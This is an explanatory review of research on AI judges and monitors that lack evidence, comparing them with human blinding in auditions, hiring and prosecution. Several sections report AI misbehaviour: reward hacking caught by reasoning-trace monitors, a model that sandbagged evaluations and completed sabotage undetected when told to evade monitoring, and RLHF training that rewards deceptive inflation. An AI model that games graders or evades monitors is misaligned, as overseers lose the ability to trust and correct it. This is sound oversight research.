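The result that looks most like proxy substitution comes from a dataset that pairs each question with a correct answer and an invented one. The judge wrongly rejected 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when it saw the relevant facts as well.

Kumar and colleagues had predicted that removing the question would make the judge less accurate. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and then mark down any response that differed. If so, the judge relied on that belief when it lacked the facts, and stopped relying on it when it was given them.

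The evidence does not establish this. The instructions were worded differently in the versions with and without the question, which may explain part of the jump. No version gave the judge the facts without the question, so it is unclear how much the question still influenced the judge once it had the facts. On the dataset with the house extension, the researchers did test every combination, and adding the question neither improved detection nor reduced false alarms.

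### The reference summary

Many teams that evaluate AI systems already have a correct answer for each test question, and might give the judge that answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the news summaries, giving the judge a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge saw besides the summary under review | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
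|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% |
| Article | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge a reference summary along with the article removed most of the article's benefit, probably because a news story has many acceptable summaries. If a sentence is faithful to the article but covers something the reference leaves out, a judge that compares the two summaries will call it unsupported. A reference works well when only one answer is right. On the dataset of correct and invented answers, the judge scored 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with the relevant facts, and 0.645 with neither.

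The reference summary is a proxy for the article, and the table's four rows cover every combination of the two, so they can be used to check for proxy substitution. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences flagged by 5 points without the article and by 39 points with it. The judge's verdicts therefore depended more on the proxy when the better evidence was available, which is the opposite of proxy substitution. The comparison is not entirely fair, because without the article the judge already flagged 80% of correct sentences and had little room to flag more. But it does show that an AI judge can rely on worse evidence even when it has better evidence.

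Kumar and colleagues think this happens because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, but they did not test that explanation. If they are right, the judge resembles the jurors in Lester, Persico and Visschers's model, who may skip the strongest evidence when something else is easier to process.

### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

A mistaken verdict does more harm if a system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had AI models revise their own work after reading a judge's report, then measured the result without a judge. The main experiment used 1,080 responses with a total of 1,664 constraints, such as length or format requirements, that a program could check. The blind judge saw the response but not the instruction, which the revising model still had. The table also gives results for questions with one correct answer and for arithmetic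 problems.

| After one round of revision | Constraints satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Error report based on the correct result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

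The blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken constraints as violated before the models revised their responses. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. When the researchers repeated the process on a subset of 300 responses, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

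A judge that cannot see the instruction is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints, as would happen if a developer had put them in a system prompt. Acting on its reports still lowered the share of satisfied constraints by 8 points, while a bare instruction to revise raised it by 6. On the question-answering task, the judge saw the question and lacked only the relevant facts, which is common in practice. Its reports did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise, so the lack of evidence may not have caused the harm. On the arithmetic task, simply telling the model to revise spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions, which shows how risky unnecessary revision can be.

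These experiments measure the harm done by false alarms but not what caused the alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the judge that was denied evidence was relying on a proxy.

### Predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions and divided them into 83 parts, each with its own pass mark. They tested 81 parts, and only 32 met their pass marks. Of these 81 results, 50 went in the predicted direction, 18 in the opposite direction, and 13 showed no effect. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders cannot confirm when the predictions were written.

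The gap between blind and informed judges mostly appeared as predicted, as did the harm from acting on a blind judge's reports. But most of the numerical predictions from the theory behind the study failed. That theory treats a judge as a control device like a thermostat. For example, the researchers expected the source to help more on questions with a wider variety of possible answers, but found no such relationship. They also expected judges to do better on long documents if they restated the source first, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665. The measurements are more reliable than the theory, but they would be a weak basis for predicting how much worse a judge will do without the source on a new task.

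### Removing the record of what an agent's tools returned

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which withholding evidence seemed not to hurt a judge's performance. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools. Each agent received a program with a known bug and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once someone fixed it. The agents could read files, search the code and run their draft tests, but could not see the fix.

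AI judges then rated the quality of each agent's work from a log of its actions. Yan and colleagues checked which tests were good by running them against the real fix and against an unrelated change to the same program. Only 208 of the 1,255 attempts passed. The researchers scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen good attempt above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

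The largest judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, scored 0.728 with the full log and 0.718 when Yan and colleagues replaced everything the tools had returned with a placeholder. The difference was well within the margin of error, which runs from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.05, so a modest loss remains possible. A judge with 14 billion parameters did lose accuracy, with its score falling by 0.047 on the attempts for which both judges gave usable ratings. On those same attempts, the larger judge's score rose by a statistically insignificant 0.023. The effect of missing evidence therefore seems to depend on the judge, though this rests on only two models from one family.

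Yan and colleagues warn that the larger judge's result does not prove the judge can be trusted without the evidence. The redacted log still contained the agent's own account of its work, which is a proxy for what happened, and the judge may have relied on it. If agents usually describe their work accurately, a judge can switch from checking the tool outputs to believing the agent without any drop in its score, and the switch would go unnoticed until an agent misreported something.

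There are other explanations. The redacted log still included the submitted test, and a capable judge might see from the code whether the test targeted the bug. The judge may also have paid little attention to the tool outputs even when it had them. Eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, could recover most of what the judge's ratings added to basic information about outcome and cost, and the agent's actions stayed in the log after redaction. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the judge relied more on the agent's account after they removed the tool outputs, so their experiment does not establish whether this substitution occurred.

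They did show that the judge readily used an easy clue. When they told it whether the submitted test had run and failed on the buggy program, its score rose from 0.728 to 0.831. This clue was informative, but other experiments have given judges misleading labels and hints.

### Disclosures that had no effect on the verdict

In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) examined whether information in a company's annual report affects an AI model's investment advice. In an exploratory experiment, they removed a disclosure with specific figures from each of 20 real reports. Removing it from a short excerpt changed the model's judgement, but removing it from the complete report made essentially no difference, even though the model could retrieve the information correctly in all 20 cases when asked.

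Liu and Liu's main experiment shows how this happens as a document gets longer. They wrote a realistic risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, for each of 12 companies. They compared the model's judgement when it saw the disclosure with its average judgement when it saw neutral text of the same length instead. In a document of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the disclosure raised the model's stated probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. The effect shrank as they added unrelated text, and somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens it became indistinguishable from that of neutral text. At 128,000 tokens, the model could still retrieve the disclosure for all 12 companies. At that length, the disclosure still shifted a larger model's stated probability of selling by 3.4 points.

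If a judge was ignoring a passage, redacting it changes nothing and gives the judge no reason to rely on a proxy instead. These results therefore don't show a judge switching to a proxy or becoming less accurate. Liu and Liu measured only whether the advice changed, and had no correct advice to compare it with.

Their finding affects how to read other experiments in which redaction makes no difference. The judge may have found an adequate substitute for the evidence, or it may never have used the evidence. To tell which is true, it is better to make the evidence more prominent than to ask the judge whether it can find it, because the judge's answer does not settle this. When Liu and Liu placed a structured summary of the disclosure's key facts just before the question, the disclosure's effect at 128,000 tokens rose to 8.5 points. Repeating the original passage there had little effect.

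### Monitors with and without the reasoning trace

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect of withholding a different kind of evidence, the reasoning trace of the model under review. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* describes how they used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini on coding tasks for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The monitor was sometimes far more effective when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

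This comparison measures only detection, so it doesn't explain why a monitor without the trace catches less. The monitor may be missing subtle cases at random, or it may be giving too much weight to something it can still see, such as a confident final message.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) similarly defines the value of a trace as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees both the user's prompt and the trace, minus that of one that sees only the prompt. By Blackwell's theorem, this difference cannot be negative, though a real monitor can do worse with the trace than without it. The same subtraction would give 30 points for both judges at the start of this section, although only one of them had begun to judge by style.

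A monitor can sometimes fill gaps in a trace from its own knowledge. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the working. Relying on its own knowledge is harmless here because the monitor and the model share a correct belief. The judge that rejected 54% of correct answers may have filled gaps in a similar way, but with beliefs that were wrong or incomplete.

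Traces can also become less informative without anyone redacting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that the traces are often shorter, and more often "empty or nearly empty". When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. A monitor that receives an empty trace has only the actions and outputs, much as if the trace had been withheld, but these results do not show what it relies on instead.

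### What a direct test would measure

To test for proxy substitution, a researcher would have to independently vary whether the judge can see the evidence and whether the proxy is present. The researcher would produce versions of each output with and without a chosen proxy, such as polished prose, but otherwise identical. The same judge would then rate every version with and without the evidence. The amount of substitution is the proxy's effect on the ratings without the evidence minus its effect with the evidence. For Judge B in the opening example, this is 40 − 0 = 40 points, and for Judge A it is zero. Agan and Starr's callback experiment made a similar comparison, with names as the proxy and criminal records as the evidence.

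The redacted logs that Yan and colleagues used would suit such a test. A researcher could edit some of them so that the agent falsely reports that its draft test worked as intended. Only a judge with the tool outputs could notice the contradiction. If the false report raised the rating much more when the outputs were missing, the judge would be relying on the agent's word in place of the evidence.

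Liu and Liu's results mean that a researcher who withholds evidence from a judge must first confirm that the evidence affects the ratings when the judge can see it. The researcher should also replace the withheld text with neutral text of the same length, as in Liu and Liu's main experiment, because length can affect a judge too. The news summaries show that a judge that already rejects nearly everything is a poor choice, because a proxy can change few of its verdicts.

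A numerical score would be better than a pass or fail. Without evidence, a judge may become unsure about most items, so even a slight preference for polished prose could change many of them from fail to pass. Style would then have a much larger effect on pass rates even if the judge's preference had not changed. This would matter to the people or systems under review, but it would need a different remedy than a stronger preference would, such as allowing the judge to say that it cannot tell.

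Chance variation can also distort results, because AI judges often give different verdicts on the same item. Guan and colleagues explain that measuring a proxy's effect only on items where it seemed to matter exaggerates the effect, since some of those items will have been selected by chance. In their own measurements, a monitor appeared to get worse at detecting deliberate underperformance as a model's training progressed, but the model had largely stopped underperforming and the measure was picking up noise. To avoid this problem, they select items using one part of the data and measure the effect using the rest.

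## Trials of blinding people and AI judges

Kumar and colleagues hid evidence that their judges needed, but blinding is meant to hide only what an overseer should ignore, such as a violinist's sex. In trials on people, blinding has helped some of the groups it was supposed to protect and harmed others.

### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, the music directors of America's leading orchestras largely picked their own players, mostly from the male students of a few teachers. Some famous conductors openly said that women played less well. Over the next two decades, most of these orchestras opened their auditions to more candidates and put a screen between the candidate and the jury, at least in the first round. Until about 1980, women made up no more than 12% of any of the five top-ranked orchestras. By the end of the century, they made up 35% of the New York Philharmonic.

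Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, tried to measure how much the screen had contributed, using audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. In auditions with a screen in every round, the share of women who won the job was 2.2 percentage points lower than the share of men, while in other auditions it was 0.6 points higher. Goldin and Rouse suspected that this was because the screen had encouraged weaker female candidates to apply, though they could not confirm it. To hold ability constant, they compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen.

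| Share who succeeded | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Whole audition (hired) | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

(The first row leaves out preliminary rounds that led to a semifinal, because only three of those lacked a screen.)

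The screen appears to help women in preliminary rounds and finals but hurt them in semifinals. However, few musicians reached the same round both with and without a screen. In finals, women succeeded in four of 17 attempts with a screen and two of 23 without. After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other details, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised a woman's chances relative to a man's by 11 percentage points in the preliminary round and 33 in the final, and lowered them by 24 in the semifinal. Each of these estimates is less than two standard errors from zero.

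They estimated that the effect on who got the job was about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. An effect that size would be large, because fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate analysis of the membership lists of 11 orchestras suggested that screens raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, again with a wide margin of error.

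Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large standard errors and the awkward semifinal result, but people remember their conclusion that the screen raised women's chances by 50% in some preliminary rounds and several times over in finals. Reason's *Junk science* quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who called the findings "not very impressive at all" and had trouble finding the source of the 50% figure. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019), Goldin replied that it came from looking only at cases involving the same people. This is consistent with the table, where the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% is a 48% increase.

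Another critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, correctly points out that none of the hiring results is statistically significant. But as The Jakarta Post notes, noisy data do not prove that the screen had no effect. The study is modest evidence that hiding a musician's sex helped women, and poor evidence of how much it helped them.

Goldin and Rouse offer a possible explanation for the semifinal result. By then a jury has already heard each woman play and may want more women in the final, so it might favour those it is confident about. A screen would prevent this favouritism as well as prejudice, because the jury could not see which players were women.

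### Anonymous résumés

Something similar may have happened when the French public employment service tested anonymous résumés. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) report that hiring firms could choose whether to take part, and those that did received résumés either with or without names, at random. These firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when they could not see the names.

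Part of the explanation may be that the firms had volunteered. Employers who avoid hiring minority candidates might have stayed out of the trial, while those who wanted to hire more of them had little reason to. If the participating firms were already favouring minority candidates, anonymity would have removed that advantage. The trial would then be a poor guide to what would happen if a law required every employer to anonymise applications.

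Behaghel and colleagues also suggest that recruiters who can see a minority name make allowances for weaknesses in the résumé. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of applicants belong to a minority, and half the applicants in each group are capable. Among majority applicants, 10% of the capable ones and 40% of the others have been out of work for a year. Among minority applicants, the figures are 30% and 40%, because discrimination elsewhere has kept more of the capable ones out of work. The table gives a well-informed recruiter's estimate of the chance that each type of applicant is capable.

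| Applicant | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no gap | 60% | 59% |
| Majority, with a gap | 20% | 26% |
| Minority, no gap | 54% | 59% |
| Minority, with a gap | 43% | 26% |

A recruiter who can see the name knows that a gap is a weaker sign of trouble in a minority applicant. If the recruiter interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of being capable, minority applicants with a gap get an interview only when their names are visible. Hiding names doesn't affect anyone else. A recruiter who can't see names is in the same position as the algorithm at the firm with prejudiced managers, which could not correct the women's ratings without data on who the women were.

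Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019) draws on a newspaper column about a trial in the Australian public service. When the organisers hid applicants' sex, reviewers shortlisted fewer women, presumably because they had been favouring women before. It is therefore worth checking which group an overseer favours before blinding it, because the group an organiser expects to help may be the one already favoured.

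### Revealing the details late

Forensic examiners have a procedure for handling information that they need but that might mislead them. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene belongs to a suspect. An examiner who has already studied the suspect's print, or heard that he confessed, may start to see matching details in the smudge. Under the procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first looks at the crime-scene print alone and writes down its features and how clear they are. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, and after that learns other details of the case only if the comparison requires them. The examiner can change the first judgement but must keep the original and note what changed.

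Ban-the-box laws also delay information, but an applicant whom an employer rejects on a bad guess never reaches the later check. A forensic examiner's first judgement eliminates nobody, and anyone who reviews the case can compare it with the final conclusion to see how much the later information changed the examiner's view.

### False labels on the same answers

For an AI judge, the equivalent of a musician's sex might be a label that gives an answer's author or date. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave AI judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached made-up labels to the texts and asked which in each pair was better, then swapped the labels and asked again. Because the texts stayed the same, only the labels could explain a change of verdict. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when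 the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The table gives the percentage-point shift towards stories with the first label in each column.

| Judge | 2025 rather than 1950 | Human rather than AI author | Educated rather than uneducated author |
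|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

The shift of 74 points means that Qwen3 235B reversed at least 74 of its 100 verdicts when the labels were swapped. Labels for the author's sex or race had little effect on any judge, and the effects had no consistent direction. This may be because developers train models not to discriminate on those grounds.

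The judges rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their verdicts, and in the 2025 experiment they never did. In the larger experiment, they mentioned them in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories, although labels had more effect on stories (23 points on average, compared with 18). Some judges mentioned labels more often, but this didn't show whether the labels had affected their verdicts. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, and its verdicts still shifted by 37 points. Qwen mentioned the author's race equally often, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An auditor will therefore learn more by swapping the labels than by reading the judge's explanations.

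Some of these preferences would be reasonable elsewhere. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and a judge that has learned this might favor the newer date even when the text contains nothing outdated. That preference is harder to justify for stories, where the date has no bearing on quality.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much labels matter when one answer is clearly better, because the judges had to choose a winner even when two texts were equally good. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine AI judges to compare résumés that differed only in a section on the applicant's activities and interests, with and without the option of a tie. When the judges had to choose a winner, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the results suggested severe discrimination against applicants from minority backgrounds. When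 ties were allowed, seven of the nine judges declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination vanished. The judges in the label experiments are also several generations old, so current ones may be more or less susceptible to labels.

### Following a record over the evidence

Other information is usually useful but misleads when it is wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied judges that check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. Teams often give such a judge a record of which documents have replaced which, but these records tend to have gaps.

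Shah and colleagues used 48 cases in which one technical standard for the internet had replaced another. In each case, an answer cited the old standard after it had been replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence stating that one replaced the other. When the judges also had a complete record of which standards had been replaced, three of the four caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

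| Judge | Texts only | Texts and faulty record | Record described as an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the faulty record than with no record. The false statement in the record doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini still caught only six errors and GPT-5.5 only ten when the entry read "no replacement recorded", which was true. Like the judge that rejected more correct sentences when it had a reference summary as well as the article, these judges neglected good evidence they had been given.

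The record also prevented some errors, which is a reason not to hide it. Some test answers correctly cited a standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such answers when it judged from the texts alone, and none when it had the record. The warning restored its ability to catch missing replacements, but the 8 false alarms also returned. The model seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

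Telling judges how to treat extra information does not always help. Shah and colleagues cite research by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which AI judges moved their scores towards earlier scores they could see, even when told to disregard them. They also cite a study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so judges do not always defer to the information they are given.

The forensic procedure suggests a different remedy, which is to get a verdict from the texts before consulting the record. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but their figures indicate how it might work. A simple lookup in the faulty record finds the 24 errors whose replacements are still listed. Gemini finds 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone, so together they would find 47 of the 48. A person would have to review the 29 answers for which Gemini suspected a replacement that the record did not contain.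 Of these answers, 23 were wrong.

Part of the problem may also be that the judges had no way to report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors missing from the record. The other three judges used it at most three times each.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that AI monitors sometimes detect more sabotage when they have less information.

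### Race-blind charging in California

A screen hides a musician completely, but text is harder to blind because readers may be able to infer the hidden fact from many small clues. California now requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report that omits names, explicit references to race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used reports from police forces across the United States to check how well this hides a suspect's race. They also developed bc2, the redaction software that prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

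Only 3.3% of reports still contained something the law required the software to remove. An early version made many more mistakes, partly because it missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a black man. The software also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law does not require. When these are counted too, 6.7% of reports still contained something that should have been removed.

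Walia and colleagues then tested whether someone could still guess the suspect's race. They used a language model to rate the racial clues in 1,445 reports and trained a statistical model to predict from these ratings whether the suspect was white. Its score was how often, given a white and a non-white suspect from the same county, it would rate the white suspect as more likely to be white. Random guessing would score 0.5.

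| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

The last row represents what a prosecutor has to know anyway. Against that baseline, the legally required redaction removes only about two-fifths of the clues to race, and the wider redaction about two-thirds. These figures were calculated as if the software made no mistakes, so the weakness is in the law's list of what to remove. A prosecutor who complies with it perfectly can still make a fair guess at race from where the incident happened.

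Prosecutors might be better or worse than the statistical model at guessing race, since they know their own counties well but a language model has read far more text. Removing every clue to race would not be sensible, because a victim's exact words may matter to the case even if the dialect hints at the speaker's race.

If most suspects in a county belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may picture every anonymous suspect as a member of it, even with few clues. Walia and colleagues point out that the prosecutor could then treat everyone equally by penalising everyone. The audit measures only how well the procedure hides race, but the researchers have recently finished a randomised trial of how race-blind charging affects decisions. Earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether prosecutors' charging decisions are biased in the first place.

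### What remains in a résumé without a name

Employers who remove names and nationalities from résumés face the same difficulty. Earlier research found that AI models could identify applicants' ethnic backgrounds mainly from the languages they listed, which an employer could easily delete. Chen and Xiao therefore tested what models could infer when every résumé listed only English. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. The versions differed only in a final section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at one of five backgrounds or at none.

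Nine AI models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, and every time when the hints were explicit. With the faintest hints, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 8.6%. The average depends on how many strong and weak hints the researchers included, so it does not show how often a real résumé would reveal someone's background. The results do show that deleting names and languages is not enough if an applicant writes about a cultural association or festival.

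An AI model can itself add clues to a person's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, which contained no names. They combined each profile with 40 invented names, half male and half female, so the men and women had identical qualifications. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple statistical model could still tell which résumés had been written for women. It scored 0.900 on ChatGPT's résumés and 0.915 on Gemini's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

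The main clue was the choice between words with almost the same meaning. Given a woman's name, the models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. Given a man's name, ChatGPT tended to write *Fachmann*, and Gemini wrote *Profi*. A recruiter reading one résumé would hardly notice the difference, but an algorithm trained on thousands of past hiring decisions might learn to use it. In this case, the problem is easy to solve by not giving the applicant's name to the model that writes the résumé.

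Half of the names were Turkish and half German, and the statistical model did barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Chen and Xiao deliberately put cultural details in their résumés, whereas the German profiles had none and the AI models evidently added few, so the two findings don't conflict.

A model that can recover a trait may also not act on it. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to score each résumé's suitability for a job, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Most models also shortlisted every applicant. But all of the résumés were strong, so this was an easy test. A model might rely on background more when applicants are borderline or the rest of the résumé is thin.

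### When blinding works

Blinding is most likely to improve decisions when the hidden information is unrelated to merit, the overseer cannot infer it, and good evidence of merit remains. Auditions held behind a screen come close to meeting all three conditions.

An orchestra benefits when its members stay and learn to play together, so a player's sex could have been relevant if women took more leave or left sooner than men. Goldin and Rouse checked and found that women took about as much leave as men and stayed about as long. In the French trial, by contrast, the name may have helped recruiters interpret the rest of the résumé fairly, even though a name is not itself evidence of merit.

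Orchestras also try to keep anyone from identifying the person behind the screen. Some lay a carpet to muffle footsteps. In others, the personnel manager asks a woman to take off her shoes and makes the footsteps himself. Candidates play short set passages for five to ten minutes, which leaves little room for a recognisable style. Jury members sometimes try to guess who is playing, but musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that the guesses are usually wrong.

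An AI judge may be harder to blind in this way. Marioriyad and colleagues cite research showing that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. Removing the author's name from an answer would not prevent this preference, but using a different model as the judge might.

Above all, a jury behind a screen still hears the candidate play, which is the best evidence of how well he or she will do the job, and it cannot skip that evidence. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, studied overseers who could. The researchers paid people to judge whether candidates had passed a threshold on a maths and science test. These evaluators knew each candidate's sex and what share of men and women had passed. They could buy up to five imperfect clues about the candidate's own performance, for five cents each.

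Evaluators bought no clues in nearly a quarter of cases, although the best strategy was always to buy at least three. They misjudged 25% of candidates, while a second set of evaluators, who had to look at all five clues, misjudged 16%. Good candidates from the group with the lower pass rate lost out most. The first set of evaluators relied on the group average because they did not look at what distinguished one person from another, even though no information had been withheld from them. An organisation that hides a biasing detail can still get this result if it leaves the better evidence optional.

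## Training a model on the verdicts of a grader that sees only part

A grader here is any overseer whose verdicts are used to train a model, whether a person, an AI judge or a reward model. An employer who misreads an application harms one applicant, but a grader's verdicts change how the model behaves, so the model learns to exploit any mistake the grader makes consistently.

After losing their sources, the two hypothetical judges were each right 60% of the time, but Judge B had also begun to favour polished answers. Suppose each judge trains a model that earns reward whenever the judge passes its answer. The table shows what the model gains by improving a faulty, plain answer.

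| Change to the answer | Gain in pass rate from Judge A | Gain in pass rate from Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault | 20 points | 20 points |
| Polish the prose | 0 points | 40 points |

Judge A and Judge B are equally accurate, but only Judge A is safe to train on. Judge A's mistakes are random, so they average out over thousands of answers and the model still learns to be correct. Judge B rewards polish twice as much as correctness, and polish is usually easier to produce.

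People make Judge B's kind of mistake too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The graders watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Learning from a partial view

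*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this sort of training teaches in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, a person compares two records of what the system did and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system is then trained to get high scores from it.

Their grader is fallible, and picks the first record with probability

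1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × *difference*))

where the difference is how much more the grader values the first record than the second, and *β* measures how reliably the grader picks the one it values more. If the grader sees everything that happened, the choice probabilities reveal the true difference in value between any two records. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore ranks behaviour correctly.

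A grader who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. In the theoretical model, the grader considers every course of events that could have produced the visible record and averages their values, weighted by how likely each seems. Training then favours whatever looks best on average to this grader.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and the grader reads only the log. The assistant has installed the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, with success adding 5 points and failure subtracting 1. The log normally records only errors, so if NumPy doesn't appear in it, either the installation worked or the assistant never tried. The assistant can instead keep a long log that proves success, but the user dislikes reading it, so a successful installation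 then earns 1 point less.

The table compares a trusting grader, who thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log means success, with a suspicious one, who puts the chance at 10%.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the trusting grader | Value to the suspicious grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install NumPy, normal log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries to install NumPy, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
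| Doesn't try | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Trying with the normal log is best for the user, but neither grader gives it the highest reward. The trusting grader gives a silent log 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 points, so the assistant learns not to try, since trying might produce an error message. The suspicious grader gives a silent log only 1.5 points, so the assistant learns to write the long log.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

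Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The system makes the grader overestimate it more than the best possible behaviour would, and so looks better. They call the second failure overjustification. Here the system makes the grader underestimate it less than the best possible behaviour would, but actually performs worse. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

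The term "deceptive" does not imply that the system intends to mislead anyone. Training reinforces the silent log because it earns a high score, whether or not the assistant represents what the grader believes. The formal definitions also overlap. The assistant that never tries also meets the definition of overjustification, because the grader slightly undervalued the silent successes that the assistant gave up.

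The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur if the best behaviour does not look best and training settles on something worse. The proof is short. For any behaviour, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for it. That requires either more overestimation or less underestimation. (The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same visible record.)

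The grader's beliefs cause problems because they stay fixed while the system changes. If the trusting grader reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the assistant skipped the installation, it would give a silent log the right score on average. Lang and colleagues prove that training would then have the right target, but they consider such a grader unrealistic.

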